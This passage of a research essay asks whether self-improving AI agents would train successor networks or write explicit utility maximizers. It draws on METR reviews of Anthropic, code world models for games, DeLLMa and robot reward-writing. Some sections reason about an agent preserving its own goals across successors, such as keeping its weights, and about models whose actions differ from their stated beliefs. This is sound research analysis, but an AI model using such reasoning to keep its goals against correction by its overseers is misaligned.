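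METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to much of Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. Outsiders can't fully check these findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

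Research judgement is harder to automate than writing faster code. In another Anthropic test, described by BeInCrypto, a model is given a research session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 suggested a better step than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview later did so in 64%. Because the test covers only sessions where the researcher went wrong, it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers overall.

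These systems help to build successors that are also trained networks. In the last stage that Anthropic describes, agents build and train models without people. Its account doesn't include a stage where agents replace the network with a hand-written program that maximizes a utility function.

### Training a successor or writing one by hand

People chose to make the successors trained networks, so the laboratories' practice is weak evidence of what an AI system would choose. But a system free to choose would also have good reasons to train its successor. Training requires only data and a way of scoring results. To write an explicit maximizer, the system would have to supply a utility for every outcome and a way to predict the probability of each outcome after each action. For a coding agent, this means predicting what a long change to a program will do and how much its users will care. No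 one knows how to write code by hand that makes such predictions for work this varied. The system could use a trained network to make them, but then most of the successor would be a trained network.

Training also allows improvement in small steps. A system can start from a network that already works, change something and measure the result. A hand-written replacement would probably do worse than the current network for most of its development, so an outer loop that keeps only improvements would reject the unfinished versions.

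The best argument for writing the successor by hand is that a system can inspect a written goal and copy it exactly. If the system instead trains a new network as its more capable successor, the network may learn a different objective, like Hubinger and colleagues' agent that seeks red objects instead of doors. If the successor acts on the wrong goal in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of missing the difference. With a written utility function, the system can compare its own copy with the successor's character by character.

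Readable code has already proved useful on a smaller scale. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025, and Google DeepMind says its advantages include code that people can understand, debug and predict. These would be strong reasons to prefer a written program to a trained network that did the job equally well.

Copying the text of a goal preserves its meaning only if the successor interprets the text in the same way. A function that gives 1 point for each bug fixed needs a way to determine whether a bug is fixed. If a trained network classifies bugs as fixed or not, a new network may classify them differently, even though the written function hasn't changed. A data centre's scheduling rule mostly avoids this problem because the centre can directly measure how much of its computing power is in use.

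A system that keeps its weights also keeps whatever goals they contain, so a goal doesn't have to be written down to be copied exactly. A system that cares a lot about keeping its goal but can't write it down accurately might do better to keep its current weights and improve its scaffold.

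## Language models that write explicit planners and reward functions

A board game has a short list of rules and a clear winner. A language model can turn those rules into a program that predicts the result of each move and scores the end of the game. A standard search algorithm can then use the program to choose moves. These planners are the clearest cases so far of a learned system writing most of an explicit utility maximizer. Nobody knows how to write one by hand for open-ended work such as fixing software.

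### From a rulebook to a planner

Researchers call such a program a code world model. An early example is WorldCoder, in which a language model writes Python functions for how actions change the world and what reward they bring, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term, along with a benchmark of 18 environments. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the method to two-player games, including card games with hidden cards. Their agent, built at Google DeepMind, learns a new game like this:

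1. It records five games played with random moves.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the records, and writes a Python program. The program's functions list the legal moves, apply a move, give the probability of each dice roll or card, and return each player's reward.
3. A script turns the records into tests. For each recorded move, the program has to predict the same next position, legal moves and reward.
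4. When a test fails, the model sees the error and revises the program, until every test passes or it has used 500 calls. Connect Four took 2 calls on average, a variant of chess about 5, and a new card game called Hand of War 144.
5. During play, Monte Carlo tree search tries out moves inside the program. It runs 1,000 simulations before each real move, concentrates on moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and uses the average results to choose.

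For card games, the model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen. In two games, the planner uses another model-written function to estimate how good an unfinished position is.

### The lines that hold the utility function

A planner for a single decision fits in a few lines of Python. Suppose a player can make a safe move or a risky one:

```python
chances = {
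    "safe":  {"win": 0.1, "draw": 0.9, "loss": 0.0},
    "risky": {"win": 0.5, "draw": 0.2, "loss": 0.3},
}

def score(outcome):
    return {"win": 1, "draw": 0, "loss": -1}[outcome]

def expected_score(move):
    return sum(p * score(o) for o, p in chances[move].items())

best_move = max(chances, key=expected_score)
```

The safe move has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The risky move has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2, so the program picks it.

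The two lines that define `score` are the utility function. If a draw were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the safe move would score 0.55 and the risky one 0.3, and the program would choose the safe move. Its choice depends on these numbers, so it is an explicit utility maximizer.

In a full code world model, a function that returns the players' payoffs when the game ends does the same job. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) calls it `returns`, and *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) calls it `get_rewards`. The language model writes this function, but the game's rules determine what counts as winning. People chose the search algorithm and connected it to the program.

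### Results against the same model playing directly

Lehrach and colleagues tested the planner on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, with the same rules and records. Seven of the games end in a win, loss or draw, and the planner played 200 matches of each:

| Game | Planner's wins | Of these, by forfeit | Draws | Planner's losses |
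|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 16 | 8 | 26 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 16 | 14 | 118 |

A player forfeits by failing to give a legal move, and the test didn't show players which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results are therefore weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are much better evidence that the planner chooses better moves, because Gemini almost always played legally in those games and still lost.

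The planner did worst at Hand of War, where 50 of its 118 losses were forfeits. In gin rummy, the program never passed all its tests, but the planner still came out ahead because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. Lehrach and colleagues report that the planner beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

Aguilar Martín repeated the Connect Four comparison with a GPT-5.4 model, and the planner won 29 games to 1. All the experiments in that paper cost about $2 in model calls. Smaller models may soon be able to write these programs. Serapio and colleagues trained a model with only 3 billion weights to produce valid programs more often, although games with hidden information remained hard for it.

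### A program that passes its tests and still loses

A planner searches for whatever its program scores highly, so a mistake in the program can make it lose games. Aguilar Martín took a small war game and added a tiebreak that decides the winner by the remaining pieces when the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones.

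A program without this rule can pass every test on a sample of random games. A planner using such a program scored 40.4% against one using the true rules, whereas an evenly matched planner would have scored about 49.5%. More simulations would probably not have helped, because the planner would have explored the same wrong endings more thoroughly.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule:

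$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, $N$ is the number of games in the test, and the play cost is how much the planner's score drops without the rule. In this case $r$ is 0.025 and the play cost is 9.1 percentage points. A test of five random games misses the rule 88% of the time, so the expected harm is 8 points. With a hundred games, the test misses it 8% of the time and the expected harm falls to 0.7 points.

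The formula covers only whether the test detects the gap. When the written rules left out the tiebreak, the language models failed to infer it from examples, however many they were given. They were translating a description of the goal into code, so an incomplete description led to an incomplete utility function.

### Games where the agent has to guess the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the agent gets no rules and has to discover what its actions do and what completes a level. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex keep a Python program with its current theory of the game, a check for whether a position meets the goal, and a planner. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

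This case comes closer than the board games to an agent becoming an explicit utility maximizer, because the agent wrote down a goal that no one had described to it. But the game set that goal, and the agent had to work out what it was. The agent also didn't come up with the design, since its workspace contained empty templates for the program and the planner, with instructions to fill them in.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov dropped these requirements to see whether they helped. One version of the agent had to keep only a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a program and planner. The most demanding version added prompts to simplify the program and tools that tested it against everything the agent had seen. The score is 100 if the agent completes every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline:

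| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program and planner | With simplification and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not run | 98.8 |

The full set of requirements raised the weakest of these models' scores by 13 points and the strongest's by less than 3, but used more than three times as many tokens. Both versions with GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels, so there was little room left to improve. Each score comes from a single run, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included them.

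The comparison suggests that a capable model gains little from having to maintain a permanent planner. It doesn't show that strong models can do without planning in code, because every version could run Python, and the description-only agent could write a short search program whenever one seemed useful.

### Expected utility for practical decisions

Farming and investing have no rulebook to translate, but a language model can estimate the probabilities and utilities itself. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, give the example of a farmer who wants to earn as much as possible and has to choose between crops such as apples, avocados and pears. Their method has four steps:

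1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather, with a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings into probabilities and draws random scenarios from them.
3. The model ranks small batches of crop-and-scenario pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal. A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the rankings into utilities.
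4. The program averages each crop's utility over the scenarios and recommends the crop with the highest average.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that an item with utility $u_i$ beats one with utility $u_j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

For example, if the model ranks apples above pears for a dry year in three of four comparisons, apples get a utility about 1.1 higher.

On farming and stock-picking problems, DeLLMa was up to 40% more accurate than other ways of prompting the same models. It computes expected utility explicitly, using utilities derived from the language model's judgements. But people designed its four steps, the user supplies the goal, and the method builds a new utility function for each decision.

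*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) puts a written utility function in the prompt and leaves the model to estimate the expected values and find the best answer itself. The function is explicit, but whether the model maximizes it depends on what happens inside the network.

Researchers can test whether a model behaves like a maximizer without examining its internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes one method, which presents the same decision in several equivalent forms. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability $p$, and missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm. Treating has an expected loss of $1-p$ and not treating has one of $2p$, so a maximizer treats whenever $p$ is above one third. It should make the same choice if the instructions instead give a threshold of one third or offer a bet at 2:1 odds.

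*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports. If it does, the details of the case shouldn't help predict the model's choice once the reported probability is known. Models often failed this test on medical diagnosis tasks, but the failures were small for the strongest models.

Even a model that passed every such test might contain no utility function. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers an implicit utility function from a model's choices, and notes that the same choice can fit different utilities depending on the model's beliefs. A model that declines to treat may assign a low probability to the disease or a large penalty to false alarms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses insurance, betting and other decisions that share a single threshold. If training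 makes a model's choices consistent across these decisions, the network acts more like a maximizer, but its code contains no new utility function.

### Reward functions that train a robot

Self-improving agents have also written explicit scoring functions for training another network. In one task in *Hyperagents*, an agent reads a description of what a simulated four-legged robot should do and writes a reward function. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot's controller to earn as much of that reward as possible. A reward function for jumping might give points for height and upward speed and subtract points for falling over.

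During the search, agents wrote rewards only for walking forward. The held-out test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible, which requires a new reward function because a robot trained to walk doesn't learn to jump. The first agent scored 0.060, partly because many of its functions didn't run. The best evolved agents had a median score of 0.372. They had built up notes on which variables the simulator provides and how to scale each part of the reward.

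Using the test's own measure of height as the reward gave only 0.348. Robots can get stuck standing tall, which earns some reward without leading to a jump, and the evolved agents almost always wrote functions that avoided this. The best function for training a robot can therefore differ from the function that defines success.

Iacob and colleagues repeated the task with the Red Queen Gödel Machine. They changed the walking task during the search, placing a larger and larger obstacle in the robot's path, and compared this curriculum with a search whose task and evaluator stayed fixed:

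| Search | Mean held-out jumping score | Searches that produced jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 0.306 | 3 of 5 |
| Curriculum | 0.365 | 5 of 5 |

The curriculum seems to help, perhaps because getting past an obstacle requires rewards that make the robot rise. But with only five searches per method, a split of 3 to 5 could easily be luck. Each method's score is an average of 30 trials, but those trials also come from only five searches.

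In these experiments, the agent writes an explicit utility function, and a network learns from it to control a robot. Once training ends, the network runs without the function, so the robot isn't an explicit maximizer. The agent isn't one either, because a language model decides what goes into the reward. Lehrach and colleagues also trained networks to play inside their code world models, since tree search can be slow. These networks could choose a move without search, but they mostly lost to the planner in games without hidden information.

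### What a planner would need to take over the agent

A maximizer can be a tool that the agent uses, or it can replace the part of the agent that makes choices. Rodionov's planners are tools, because Codex writes them, decides when to run them and can act without them. The workspace also starts empty for each new game. In Lehrach and colleagues' system, the planner chooses every move once a match begins, but it can do nothing outside that game. The planners in both systems take their goal from the task, as do the search methods that GPT-4 wrote in STOP.

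To replace the learned core, a planner would have to choose all of the agent's actions, including edits to the agent's own code, by predicting and scoring their results. The agent would also have to retain the planner between tasks.

A programmer could build a rough version of this today. Before each action, the scaffold could ask a language model for ten options, have it estimate the probabilities of five outcomes for each, score the outcomes with a written function, and carry out the option with the highest expected score. A task with 100 actions would require 5,000 probability estimates. The extra computation would be worthwhile only if the function's scores led to better choices than the model makes on its own.

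Some of the evidence suggests that agents will move in this direction. Planners written by language models won almost every game of Connect Four, and selection by test score would favour an agent that used one. Once written, planners need very little compute to run. Self-rewriting agents have already added small scoring routines for choosing between bug fixes and between parent agents, so they might extend explicit scoring to more decisions as models get better at predicting outcomes.

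But the largest gains come from games, where the rules are exact and a program can check who has won. For most other work, the planner would need probabilities and scores from a trained network, so its choices would still depend mostly on the network. Rodionov's results also suggest that stronger models gain less from a permanent planner, at least on these puzzles.

Code can also replace a language model without maximizing anything. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, write game-playing programs that chose every move without calling a model. Across 16 one-player games, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The search favoured programs that earned more reward, whether or not those programs compared expected scores. Lou and colleagues consider a full world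 model unnecessary for complex games in which a fairly simple strategy does well. In two-player games, they expect that code would often need to search ahead because a good move depends on the opponent's reply, and they left most of the choices to the language model.
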